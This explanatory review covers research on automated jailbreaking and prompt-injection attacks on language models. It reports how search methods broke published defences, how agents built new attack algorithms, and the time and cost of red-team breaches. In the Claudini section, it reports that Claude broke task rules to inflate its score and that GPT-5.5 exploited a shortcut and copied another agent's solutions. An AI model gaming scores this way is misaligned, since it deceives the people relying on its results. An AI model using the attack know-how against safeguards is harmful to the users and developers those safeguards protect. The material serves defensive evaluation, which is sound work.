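Ren and colleagues got much better results by letting the detector adapt to the batch of texts it was about to judge, without telling it which were machine-written. This works because texts from the same model and rewriting method resemble one another, so the detector can recognise them as a group even when a single rewritten abstract might pass as human. In the third round this detector caught 99% of AI-written sentences. Judging from the published accuracy figures, it also wrongly flagged about one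 human sentence in ten, as did the conventional detector. That error rate would be far too high for accusing individual students, but it may be acceptable for estimating how much of a large collection is machine-written. The method also needs a batch with enough text from the same source.

### Changes in human writing

Human writing also changes over time, which can cause detectors to mislabel it as AI-written. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on scientific abstracts from 2010 and tested them on abstracts from the following decade, before ChatGPT existed. One detector correctly recognised 86% of human sentences from 2010 but 73% of those from 2020. A widely used method for estimating the share of AI text in a collection attributed 15% of sentences in the 2020 abstracts to AI, when the true figure was presumably close to zero.

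Current detectors may show a mild form of this. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as detectors. In its tests, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents as AI-written, but 0.5% (about four) of 812 news articles published after its release. The only evidence that people wrote those articles is that the detector Pangram classified them as human.

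Retraining a detector to keep up with changes in human writing is harder than retraining it for a new language model. A detector company can generate as much text as it likes from a new model and label it with certainty, but it can't be certain that recent writing is human, because anything published since 2022 may be partly machine-written. Ren and colleagues, who discussed the problem with companies in the field, know of no solution except paying people to write under conditions that rule out AI help. Even then, paid writing may differ from what people write otherwise.

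## How automated attackers search, and why defences that passed fixed tests fail

Automated attacks on language models work by trial and error, as did the coding agent that Ren and colleagues used against AI-text detectors. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that most of these attacks share. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores each by how close it came to the goal, selects the most promising, updates its method for generating new ones, and repeats.

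How well an automated attacker searches depends heavily on how its attempts are scored. If it learns only whether an attempt succeeded, and the defence stops every early attempt, all the candidates look equally bad and the search is no better than guessing. Attackers therefore look for finer feedback. They may, for example, have a second AI model rate each reply from 1 to 10, so that a partial answer scores higher than a flat refusal. A fixed test set doesn't use this feedback, because its inputs stay the same regardless of the replies.

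### Ways to run the loop

Search methods differ in the access and feedback they need. An attacker may have full white-box access, plain black-box access, or something in between, where the system returns probabilities along with its output.

| Method | Access | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | White-box | How the model's internal calculations respond to changes in the input |
| Reinforcement learning | Black-box, though probabilities help | A numerical score for each attempt |
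| Evolutionary search | Black-box | The replies, and a second model's rating of them |
| A language model rewriting its own attempts | Black-box | Its earlier attempts and the replies |

Gradient search comes from research on image classifiers, where versions that needed little compute broke defences far more reliably than people could. It works less well on text because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. An attacker who has calculated a helpful change must switch to the nearest real token, which may not help at all. The best-known version for language models, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG (2023), makes about 256,000 queries to tune a string of 20 tokens. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver point out in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (2026) that the resulting strings are usually meaningless, so filters for improbable text easily catch them.

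In reinforcement learning, the attacker is a language model, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The attacker may learn to raise the score without achieving the goal. Nasr and colleagues saw this happen with one defence, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure that each had achieved the goal.

Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidate attacks and has a language model produce variations on the good ones. Nasr and colleagues' version usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and its results varied a lot between runs.

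The last method in the table, also from 2023, uses one language model to jailbreak another. In PAIR, the attacking model writes an attempt, reads the reply and tries again. TAP follows several lines of attack at once and drops the unpromising ones. Neither changes the attacker's weights, so the attacker improves only if it can work out from its failed attempts what to try next. The attacker may also refuse, because its developers trained it to avoid such work. People designed all of these methods, but AI agents have since begun to devise new ones.

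### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break twelve defences. The developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team chose the search method that seemed most likely to work and adapted it to the defence's design.

Three of the defences add to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers that screen for malicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON use a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel has a model repeat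 a secret key while it processes the suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it.

Reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of the test goals against RPO and on all of them against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also got past Data Sentinel in every case. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of attacks on a fixed test, but evolutionary search got past it in 96% of cases.

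The table shows results for the other seven defences, which Nasr and colleagues tested on AgentDojo. In this benchmark, an AI assistant encounters injected instructions while carrying out office and travel tasks. The success rates are percentages of about 80 test cases. The fixed test tried one standard attack on each case, while the evolutionary search could make up to 800 queries.

| Defence | Fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search on GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
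|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

Some of the difference may come from the extra tries, but the search seldom needed many. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the median successful search took 13 queries. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching raised this to 14, Model Armor to 22 and PIGuard to 46. PIGuard resisted best, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

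The results also depended on the model under attack. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, and the search did worse on it than on Gemini in every row. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a drop that chance alone is unlikely to explain, although Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defences add no robustness. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

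Keeping MELON's design secret helped only a little. With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search bypassed MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of the published method.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Together, the participants beat every challenge, including 29 scenarios that the evolutionary search also attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of those. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. So by 2025 an automated attacker performed about as well as a persistent contestant, and anyone with enough computing power can run many copies of it at once.

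Some defences did slow human attackers down. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON cut the success rate from 11.1% of submissions to 0.4%, so a success took about 250 submissions instead of about 9. Other defences had no such effect. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 29% to 44%.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that success on a small fixed test gives a false sense of security, because a defence may only have memorised the known attacks. They recommend testing against attackers who know the design and have plenty of computing power. Some of these attackers should be people, since automated search still misses some weaknesses. Even if all these attacks fail, that does not prove the defence secure. The researchers did not measure how hard each defence was to break, so their results do not show how long its valid period would be.

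### What a 97% success rate counts

Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning both take some engineering. Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether an ordinary reasoning model, which plans in hidden notes before it replies, could jailbreak other models with only written instructions. The four attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models about each of 70 harmful requests, in categories such as cybercrime, poison and weapons, for a total of 2,520 conversations. Three AI judges rated every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. On a sample of 100 replies, the judges' average ratings agreed closely with those of the three researchers.

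The study's best-known figure is an overall success rate of 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counts as a success if any of the four attackers obtained a top-rated reply from any of the nine targets, so each request had 36 conversations in which to succeed. If conversations succeeded independently and with equal probability, a success rate of about 9% per conversation would be enough to produce the 97%.

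Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the requests. Qwen3 235B succeeded on 13%, largely because it kept telling the targets what it was planning. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one attacker a top-rated reply on 90% of the requests, GPT-4o on 61%, and Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%, or two requests.

Conversation clearly made a difference. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave top-rated replies to only 4% of them. The attacker's ability to reason probably mattered too. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, got only four top-rated replies out of 900 when used as the attacker on a subset of the requests. But this was only one model, and it may have been a poor attacker for other reasons.

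Hagendorff and colleagues call the attackers autonomous and say they make jailbreaking accessible to non-experts. The attackers ran without supervision, but their instructions came from extensive pretesting and included suggested strategies, and the models added little to them. A brief order to jailbreak the target did not seem to work, so someone with expertise had to write the instructions, though anyone with a copy could then have used them.

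The researchers also tested a defence that added a fixed reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse harmful requests. With DeepSeek-R1 attacking on ten of the requests, only 5 of 900 replies got the top rating. This is encouraging, but nobody redesigned the attack to get around the reminder, so this is the kind of result Nasr and colleagues warn against trusting. The researchers also did not measure how the reminder affected harmless requests. The targets are old by now, since Hagendorff and colleagues first posted the study in August 2025.

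### One defence, two scores

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how attackers' success grows with more rounds. Each of their 21 scenarios gives an AI system a job, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets, and lets the attacker write part of the material the system works on. A program checks whether the output breaks a specific rule, for example by revealing a password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see all its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defender began each round with no memory of the previous one. The table shows the share of contests that attackers won against each defender.

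| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A one-round test would have found no successful attacks on GPT-5.4 in 315 contests. Within 15 rounds, attackers had won 30 of those contests. Success rates were still rising when the experiment stopped, so a longer one would presumably have found higher rates.

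Jain and colleagues ran three of the scenarios with an attacker that could not see its earlier attempts, to separate the effect of learning from that of extra tries. It won none of 36 contests, while an attacker with the full record and the same 15 tries won 13. The sample is small, so the true win rate for the attacker without a record could be as high as 10%. Still, simple repetition seems to be much less effective against these models than it was against Llama 2 in the experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues.

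Several other choices changed the score:

- **The attacker.** Opus won 53 of its 315 contests as attacker and GPT-5.4 won 17, so a low success rate may only mean that the attacker was weak or reluctant.
- **The defender's memory.** In a separate experiment, attackers won 57% of contests against defenders that started afresh each round and 31% against defenders that remembered the earlier rounds. Users of most chatbots can open a new conversation whenever they like, so the higher figure is probably the more relevant one.
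- **The scoring rule.** A broader rule, which also counted protected details that appeared inside refusals, raised the number of successes from 108 to 152. Jain and colleagues had also given slightly different figures, 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML.

Jain and colleagues also replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. The attacks worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two models. This helps to explain why fixed test sets are so easy to pass. Testing a model on attacks that beat other models shows little about whether an attacker could find new ones against it. The results also depended on which model the attacks were found against. Attacks found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 72% of trials, but those found against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 5%.

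Running the attacker again after a repair shows which weaknesses the repair closed. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions telling them to distrust later text that contradicts earlier text, then repeated six scenarios. Attackers won 26% of contests, down from 41%. In two scenarios where the attacker had to fake authority, successes fell from 23 in 90 contests to none. But in a scenario about leaking another user's password, attackers won 18 of 45 contests both before and after the change.

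### Attackers that train during the attack

The attackers in that benchmark could consult a record of their attempts, but their weights stayed the same. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that uses the target's replies to adjust its own weights after each batch of attempts. It had 120 attempts at each forbidden request and started from scratch with every new request. It succeeded on an average of 72.4% of requests across four target models. Without the training, the same attacker succeeded on 55.9% with 120 attempts and about 9% with a single attempt. All three figures are for the same four targets, so a developer could truthfully report any of them.

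Training raised the attacker's success rate by 9 to 23 percentage points in all twelve combinations of target and starting attacker. In the one case that Hu and colleagues examined more closely, the untrained attacker needed about 17 times as many attempts to match the trained one. They graded success with the same classifier that had supplied part of the training signal, which could have inflated the gain, but an independent judge ranked the methods in the same order.

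With the same limit of 120 attempts, PAIR and TAP succeeded on only about 14% and 15% of requests, far fewer than independent attempts did. This seems to conflict with *Adaptive Adversaries*, where attackers did better because they could see earlier attempts. The size of the attacking model may explain the difference. Hu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model, which may be too small to learn much from reading about its failures, whereas Jain and colleagues used leading commercial models.

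Training an attacker doesn't help if the target refuses everything. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, dealt with this by training the attacker on progressively harder targets, from a weakened copy of the model up to the original. Making the copies requires white-box access, so outsiders can use this method only on models whose weights are public.

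The test used four requests on which an untrained attacker had failed thousands of times against gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. After the attacker trained on the sequence, between 26% and 61% of single prompts succeeded, depending on the request. When it trained directly against the original model, 16% succeeded on one request and none on the other three. Results against Google's Gemma 4 31B were less consistent, ranging from under 1% to 50%, and some training runs produced no successes.

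The sequence was less useful when one attacker trained on eight requests at once. On 39 new requests, 44% of that attacker's prompts succeeded against Gemma and 54% against gpt-oss-120b, compared with 60% and 63% for an earlier training method. A training run cost about $50 for a single request and $200 for several. As Burzyński and colleagues note, AI companies now use automated attackers to find weaknesses in their own models before release, and OpenAI has trained one called GPT-Red for this purpose.

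### Whether only weak defences fail

The objection that researchers have mostly beaten weak academic defences is partly right. Several of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke are little more than a few lines of added instructions or a small classifier. The team also left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted material. In most of the scenarios the team chose, attacks on such systems would fail because the injected text arrives too late to change the plan. However, these systems can handle only a limited range of tasks.

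Good design can also make an ordinary model much harder to attack. Jain and colleagues ran an open competition in which teams built defences around the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, and other teams' programs attacked them for up to ten rounds. Among defences without serious technical failures, the best lost 8.5% of its contests and the worst lost 32%. In a separate set of tasks, the team with the best defence also gave helpful answers to about 98% of harmless requests at the first attempt.

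But commercial products fail too. Model Armor, for example, did worse against the search than PIGuard, an academic classifier. The models in *Adaptive Adversaries* are also commercial, and expert attackers with automated tools broke one version of Anthropic's safeguard classifiers. Still, the stronger systems took longer to break or were broken less often.

Fixed tests are bad at identifying which systems are stronger. In the AgentDojo results, eleven pairings of a model with a defence had a perfect score against the fixed attack, but the search succeeded against them in 47% to 89% of cases.

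## AI agents that devise new attack methods

AI can speed up an attacker by running a known search method faster or by writing a better one. Running a method faster only finds the same weaknesses sooner, while a new method can find weaknesses that the old one would miss however long it ran. Defenders can run a known method, such as a fuzzer, before release until it finds nothing new, but they can't do this with a method that doesn't exist yet. Until recently only people invented methods, so new classes of attack appeared at the pace of human research. Nasr and colleagues write that human ingenuity is still the main source of new attacks in computer security, except where an attack is a fairly simple search, such as password cracking.

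### An early test on image classifiers

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do some of this research. It used 75 defences for image classifiers, each meant to keep a classifier accurate when someone has subtly altered a picture. Of these, 51 came from real research code and 24 from a self-study course that had simplified the code for learners. An agent received the paper describing a defence and its code, and had to write a program that produced pictures to fool the defended classifier. Security researchers had been publishing papers on this task for years, and had broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defences.

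In March 2025 the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. Another, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences, so success on the exercises was a poor guide to research ability. In the July 2025 conference version, which has the latest reported scores, Carlini and colleagues combined several agents and broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences. Those models are now more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

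### Claudini

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave agents the more general task of writing attack algorithms that work on many models. Like GCG, these algorithms use gradient search to find a short string that makes a model produce a chosen output when added to a prompt. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, wrote and revised the search program, not the strings themselves. It started with code and results for 33 earlier methods, and a script scored each new version under a fixed compute budget.

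The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a safeguard classifier from OpenAI whose weights anyone can download. An attack succeeded if the classifier passed a harmful request as safe. The agent developed its methods on a single request, in two independent runs of 100 iterations. Panfilov and colleagues then tried the methods on 40 other requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best earlier method succeeded on 19 (48%), and the best methods from the two runs on 30 and 32 (75% and 80%). These two were selected by their scores on the same 40 requests, so their figures are probably a little too high, but the gap is large and appeared in both runs. An earlier abstract of *Claudini* gave 40% for the agent's methods and at most 10% for earlier ones, which suggests the size of the advantage depends on how the test is set up.

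In the second experiment, the agent practised on the abstract task of making three small models output random tokens. The comparison was stricter than in the first experiment because Panfilov and colleagues also used a standard tuning program to adjust the 25 best earlier methods, with 100 trials for each. They then tested the resulting methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist prompt injection, by trying to make it print one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. The agent's best method succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned earlier method. Nasr and colleagues had already broken this type of defence on a different test, so the agent improved on existing attacks but was not the first to succeed.

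These methods all required white-box access, so outsiders can't use them on Claude or GPT-5.5, though the companies that own those models can. Panfilov and colleagues see little potential for high-risk misuse, partly for this reason.

### How much was new

Most of the progress came from merging parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. For instance, the agent's best method on the random-token exercise was one of 46 variants of a single merged design, all of which changed only its settings. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to get a stalled search moving again. Panfilov and colleagues report no fundamental novelty. They suspect that their set-up partly explains this, because the agent had to run a complete attack to test any idea, whereas a human researcher can try out half-formed ones. They therefore regard the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

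They also ran the random-token exercise with a much smaller starting library that contained only GCG. The table shows the best loss in each case. Loss measures how far the model is from producing the desired output, and zero is perfect.

| Method | Best loss |
|---|---|
| Best earlier method, untuned | 3.78 |
| Best earlier method, tuned automatically | 1.70 |
| GPT-5.5, starting with GCG only | 6.03 |
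| GPT-5.5, starting with the full library | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, starting with GCG only | 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, starting with the full library | 0.12 |

Without the library, Opus still beat the best untuned method but not the best tuned one. It had internet access and used it to find another published method, so even this result overstates what it could do unaided. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings and made little progress.

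The agents also needed supervision. Late in one of the safeguard runs, Claude started breaking rules, such as the length limit on the added string, to improve its score. Its score on the training request improved greatly, but its attacks worked no better on new requests. GPT-5.5 found an unintended shortcut in the random-token exercise within eight attempts, and in another run it looked up the solutions of a Claude agent using the same computers. The researchers had to step in both times. People had also chosen the problem, collected the library and written the scoring script, so the agents automated only part of a researcher's job.

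### Dependence on published attacks

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RedDarwin*, found a similar dependence with black-box access to commercial models. They built a library by turning 47 published jailbreak methods into working code, which an agent then revised, combined and added to. An agent running Kimi K3 tried 20 forbidden requests on Gemini 3.8 Flash, with up to ten queries for each. It succeeded on 25% without the library, 50% with the published methods and 75% when it also had the agent-developed ones. These figures are rough because the test used only 20 requests. In a separate test of 50 requests, an agent with the full library succeeded on all of them against GPT-5.6 Sol and on 92% against Claude Sonnet 5.

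Combinations of old methods also transferred better than inventions. The three best of each scored about equally on the models the agent had practised on, but on three other models the combinations succeeded on an average of 72% of requests and the inventions on 55%.

Old attacks can also become useful again. When the agent revised the 47 published methods one at a time, 44 of them improved, and their average success rate on the practice models rose from 19% to 47%. A fix that stops a published attack may therefore leave its underlying idea usable in a new attack.

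Agents thus still take most of their ideas from people, but they combine and tune those ideas much faster than people do. Assembling a library of attacks is also becoming easier. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), for example, describes a system that turns jailbreak papers into runnable code, and reports near-perfect reproduction. If researchers stopped publishing attacks, agents would have fewer new ideas to work with, but the dozens of methods behind these results are already public. Defenders who test their own systems would also lose a source of attacks.

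Agents seem to have become able to use earlier work only fairly recently. In early 2025, Carlini and colleagues found that giving an agent the published attack paper for a defence did not significantly raise its success rate. Better models may explain the change, but the agents in *Claudini* also had working code and scores, which are easier to build on than a paper.

### What agents keep between attacks

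A jailbreak prompt may stop working after the next update, so an agent's findings are more useful if they also help against new targets. In *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), an agent keeps research notes and a program that writes jailbreak prompts. The agent needs only black-box access to the targets. In each cycle, it edits the program, tests it for five minutes, keeps the edit if the score improves and records what it has learned.

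One experiment measured how much an agent gains from being free to change its method. Three versions of the agent started with the same nine known techniques and attacked GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles. In the later cycles, the version that could change only numerical settings succeeded on 46% of attempts on average. The version that could also add prompt templates averaged 64%, and the version that could rewrite the whole program averaged 79%. The last two versions were almost level in their best single cycles, at 83% and 85%, so the freedom to rewrite the program mainly helped the agent keep finding attacks that worked.

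As in *Claudini*, much of what the agent produced combined known techniques. Against two more resistant models, two techniques that Gautam and colleagues call inventions accounted for 97% of the successes. But researchers had published at least one of them in 2024, and the agent's instructions included hints for attacking such models.

To test transfer, Gautam and colleagues sent 200 of the agent's successful prompts to five models that it had not attacked. The prompts succeeded 40% of the time on average, compared with 23% for the best existing collection. Success rates ranged from 88% on GPT-4.1-mini to 3% on GPT-5.2. A second set of prompts, developed against the more resistant models, raised the rate on GPT-5.2 to only 8.5%. These tests replayed fixed prompts, so they don't show how well the program and the notes would help an agent adapt to a new target. The researchers also did not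 test whether the notes help anyone repair a model.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, point out that when a stored attack fails on a new system, the weakness may be gone or the attack may just be a poor fit. Their agent instead stores explanations of why attacks work, along with the condition that makes each attack possible and the evidence that would refute the explanation. For example, one explanation is that a coding assistant accepts a person's claim to own something without checking. Seeing the assistant verify ownership would refute the explanation for that assistant. The agent must write its explanation before designing the attack, and it keeps the explanation only after at least three confirmations.

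The targets were Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each tested with three Chinese models on three sets of tasks. The agent collected 117 explanations. Mao and colleagues then allowed one attack on each new task, without feedback. Attacks based on the explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the strongest alternative, a stored program from AutoRISE.

That comparison favours the explanations in two ways. First, none of the rival search methods did as well as replaying the attacks that came with the three test sets, which succeeded about 37% of the time. Second, the explanations came from stronger AI models than most of the rivals used. When Mao and colleagues reran their agent on the rivals' model, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the target, it tied with the best rival on one set of tasks, led by one percentage point on another and by eleven on the third. AutoRISE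 was not in that comparison. There is better evidence for the approach in a test where the agent did not have to say what would refute its explanations, which lowered its success rate by 13 points on average.

The explanations transferred fairly well. When explanations learned on one model were used on another, their success rate was on average 88% of that achieved by the target model's own explanations. Moving them between Claude Code and Codex lowered their success rate by 6 to 9 percentage points. They transferred less reliably between types of task. Explanations from one test set succeeded 54% of the time on a second but only 8% on a third.

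Mao and colleagues also used the explanations to design a patch for each family of weaknesses, such as an authorisation check before a risky action. On one test set, the patches together cut the attack success rate by 41 percentage points, to about 35%, 14 points lower than with a general-purpose safeguard classifier. This suggests that knowing why an attack works helps engineers to fix more than that one attack. But people designed the patches, and the test used attacks that the agent had prepared beforehand. The researchers did not run the agent against the patched systems, where it might have found ways around the new checks.

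### A minimum test for new defences

Panfilov and colleagues propose requiring every new defence to withstand an agent like theirs, and argue that claims of robustness are not credible otherwise. The proposal addresses a real problem, since a proper adaptive attack used to take an expert's time.

Several of the same researchers have since used an agent to test a defence of their own. The defence, described in *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), limits how much parts of a model attend to untrusted text. Over 50 iterations, the agent adapted an attack from *Claudini* to this defence. The adapted attack still reached a 50% success rate, but it needed about three times as much computation as against the undefended model. The defence would arguably have failed a pass-or-fail test, but the computation needed is a more useful measure because it shows how much work the defence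 adds for an attacker.

Agents can also separate strong defences from weak ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from an AI system under nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked replies before the user saw them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, ordinary code can check for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise every harmful reply.

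A defence can also pass a test because the attacker is weak. Shilov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train black-box attackers. The one trained against their own defence succeeded on only 3% of goals, while one trained against a rival defence succeeded on 10%, probably because the first had too few successes to learn from. When they set the protected model to reason less before answering, an attacker trained against that setting succeeded on 36% of goals. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, left one automated adaptive attack out of its stress tests because the attack barely improved on the original fixed attacks.

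The proposal is therefore a reasonable minimum, provided that the agent is capable. Developers have little incentive to choose a strong attacker for their own product, so they should show that the same agent, with the same library and budget, can break a comparable defence that is known to be weak. They should also report what access the agent had, since white-box and black-box tests measure different things.

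## What a working attack costs in time, money and queries

Attackers have broken nearly every defence described so far, but some breaches took far more work than others. Researchers measure that work in hours of expert time, in money, or in queries (messages sent to the system under attack). A defence can look strong on one measure and weak on another.

### Attacks by people

In early 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its safeguard classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over seven days, participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and held more than 300,000 chats, as Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues recount in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026). Four of them got harmful answers to all eight target questions, but only one used a fully universal jailbreak. (Sharma and colleagues count four universal jailbreaks, apparently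 one for each of these participants.)

The four successful participants reported an average of 27 hours each, or about 108 hours in total. That is only 3% of the 3,700 hours the whole crowd spent, which works out to 925 hours for each person who succeeded. The larger figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to try, because nobody knows in advance who will succeed. Elapsed time matters more to Anthropic, since a crowd offered a cash prize needed no more than a week. A single universal jailbreak is too little evidence for a reliable average. One success in 3,700 hours is consistent with a true average anywhere from about 700 hours to more than 100,000.

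The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests leading AI models, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to get past the second's. A December 2025 UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

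Part of the rise comes from the second system requiring a new attack. On the first system, the expert found and applied an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time spent devising it. Resisting published attacks is a real improvement because it keeps out people who can only copy them, but the rise doesn't show that devising an attack became 40 times as hard.

The comparison also covers only one topic and two systems. Xander Davies, who leads the AI Security Institute's red team, gave other attack times in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). One model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse but 10 minutes on other harmful topics. The team needed about 30 minutes to break some companies' recent models and 5 hours to break others. Resistance can therefore vary almost as much between topics on one model as it did between the two systems in the institute's report.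 Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and credited the improvement mainly to companies' investment in defences, not to smarter models. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness.

### Attack times in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI reported that the institute had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts on its own. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it provided kept the institute from checking whether the final set-up worked.

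The next model, GPT-5.6, did no better. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Unlike ordinary attackers, its testers could read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw each classifier's verdict immediately. By launch, OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

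The newest result is better for the defender. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that four private red-teaming organisations had found no qualifying jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra, although they could see which safeguard stage had blocked each attempt. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour while leaving the model able to do the task. However, OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company added protections against them.

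| System | Testers | Topic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system, 2024–25 | AI Security Institute | Biology | Universal jailbreak in 10 minutes, with a published attack |
| Unnamed system, six months later | AI Security Institute | Biology | Universal jailbreak in over 7 hours, with a new attack |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AI Security Institute | Hacking | Universal jailbreak in 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | AI Security Institute | Hacking | Universal jailbreak in every round, often within hours, with privileged access |
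| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Four private organisations | Several, including hacking | No qualifying jailbreak, with privileged access |

The rows don't form a trend, because the topic, the testers and their access all changed. The private testers' result can't be converted into an attack time without knowing how many hours they worked. Attackers also improve, and Davies said that the red team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. If attack times stay at six or seven hours, defences may still have become much stronger against attackers whose methods haven't changed.

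### An automated attack with one bit of feedback

The institute's experts automate some of their work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a chatbot refused to explain how to make a biological weapon. The testers then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it answered.

In February 2026 the institute published a much more ambitious automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Davies and colleagues used it against the biology classifiers on two commercial models. They had black-box access and learned only whether the classifier had flagged each query. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they knew of no earlier attack of this kind that had beaten these classifiers.

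The search produces a string of text that an attacker can put in front of many different requests. Davies and colleagues tested these strings on biology questions they had not used in the search, and graded the answers on whether they contained specific technical details. Without the attack, the average score was zero on both systems.

| | Anthropic's classifiers (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI's input classifier (GPT-5) |
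|---|---|---|
| Date of the version attacked | November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Running cost | $330 | $210 |
| Cost per query | 0.05 cents | 0.03 cents |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score within 50 queries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

Simple additional prompting raised the average score on Claude to 68%. All the averages leave out attempts that returned nothing, so an attacker would have to send some questions more than once. Each query in the search cost less than a tenth of a cent, so the repeats would hardly affect the total cost.

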